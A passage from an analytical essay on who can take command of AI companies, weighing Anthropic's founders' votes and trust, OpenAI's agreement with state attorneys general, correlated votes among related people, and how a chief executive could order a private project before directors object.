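The smallest group that can take command of a company can change when the company raises money or lists its shares. Before Anthropic's listing, The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders* that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power. The group of four founders in the table is therefore newer than the trust, which dates from 2023.

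The group also gets smaller as founders leave. Four founders are enough while six or seven remain, three while four or five remain, and two when three remain. Once too few remain for the founders to keep their share, Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic.

At OpenAI, a change would probably need approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Fried, a commentator quoted in Fortune (2026), said he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the October 2025 agreement because its structure was hurting its valuation in a listing. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants". The attorneys general could refuse, and the agreement does not oblige them to give up their conditions to raise OpenAI's valuation.

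### What a count of people leaves out

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but people who know one another don't vote independently. Dario and Daniela Amodei are two of the seven people who direct Anthropic's founders' share. If all seven voted independently, each sibling's vote would decide the outcome in 31% of the combinations of the other six votes. If the siblings always voted together, their votes would decide it in 62.5% of the combinations of the other five, the same as a chief executive with a tie-breaking vote on a board of six. No public record shows how often they disagree, so the true figure could be anywhere in between.

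Friendship can have a similar effect on people who are formally independent. In the case over Musk's 2018 pay at Tesla, the judge looked closely at how long Musk had known the directors who negotiated with him. Counting votes treats those directors like any others and doesn't measure how reluctant they would be to vote against a friend.

Anthropic's other founders also work at a company that Dario Amodei runs, so he could probably persuade three of them more easily than three strangers. But working together could also make them harder to persuade, because colleagues see more of one another's decisions than outside directors do, and the founders may be the first to notice that one of them has changed.

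Some people have influence at a firm but don't count toward the smallest group that can take command of it. Ben Mann co-leads Anthropic's experimental products team and has been with the company since its founding in January 2021. Anthropic considers it fair to call him a co-founder, but according to a footnote in the filing, he is not a member of the founders' company and will not take part in deciding how it votes. He could still argue with the seven founders or resign in protest, and a well-known employee's resignation might influence them more than a trustee's letter.

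#### Several votes based on one report

Six directors who read the same report from the chief executive's staff are not judging independently. If the report omits a private project, all six will probably miss it, and it will not matter how many votes are needed to stop it. A larger board might even do worse if each director assumes somebody else has checked.

The size of the smallest group would be a better measure of protection if its members had different sources of information. A director who could send an engineer to inspect the computers would add more protection than one who received the same papers as the other directors.

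#### Removing a leader and giving orders

The power to dismiss people is different from the power to direct a company's work. Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions, according to Bilanz, but the trustees cannot tell an engineer to start a training run. Popular AI pointed out that they also don't personally approve each refusal by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, or each restriction on how customers use it.

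If three trustees wanted to use Anthropic's models for a private purpose and the present directors and chief executive refused, the trustees would have to find four directors who agreed with them. Those directors would have to appoint a chief executive willing to give the order. That makes eight people, or fewer if some trustees took board seats themselves. The new chief executive would still need staff or AI systems to carry out the order, and the founders and employees might meanwhile try to overrule the trust.

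A sitting chief executive such as Dario Amodei, Altman or Sundar Pichai could give the same order without any votes, and it would stand until enough directors learned of it and objected. For a project that takes only a few days, the smallest group that can take command may therefore be the chief executive and the few people needed to do the work, whatever the table lists for the board.
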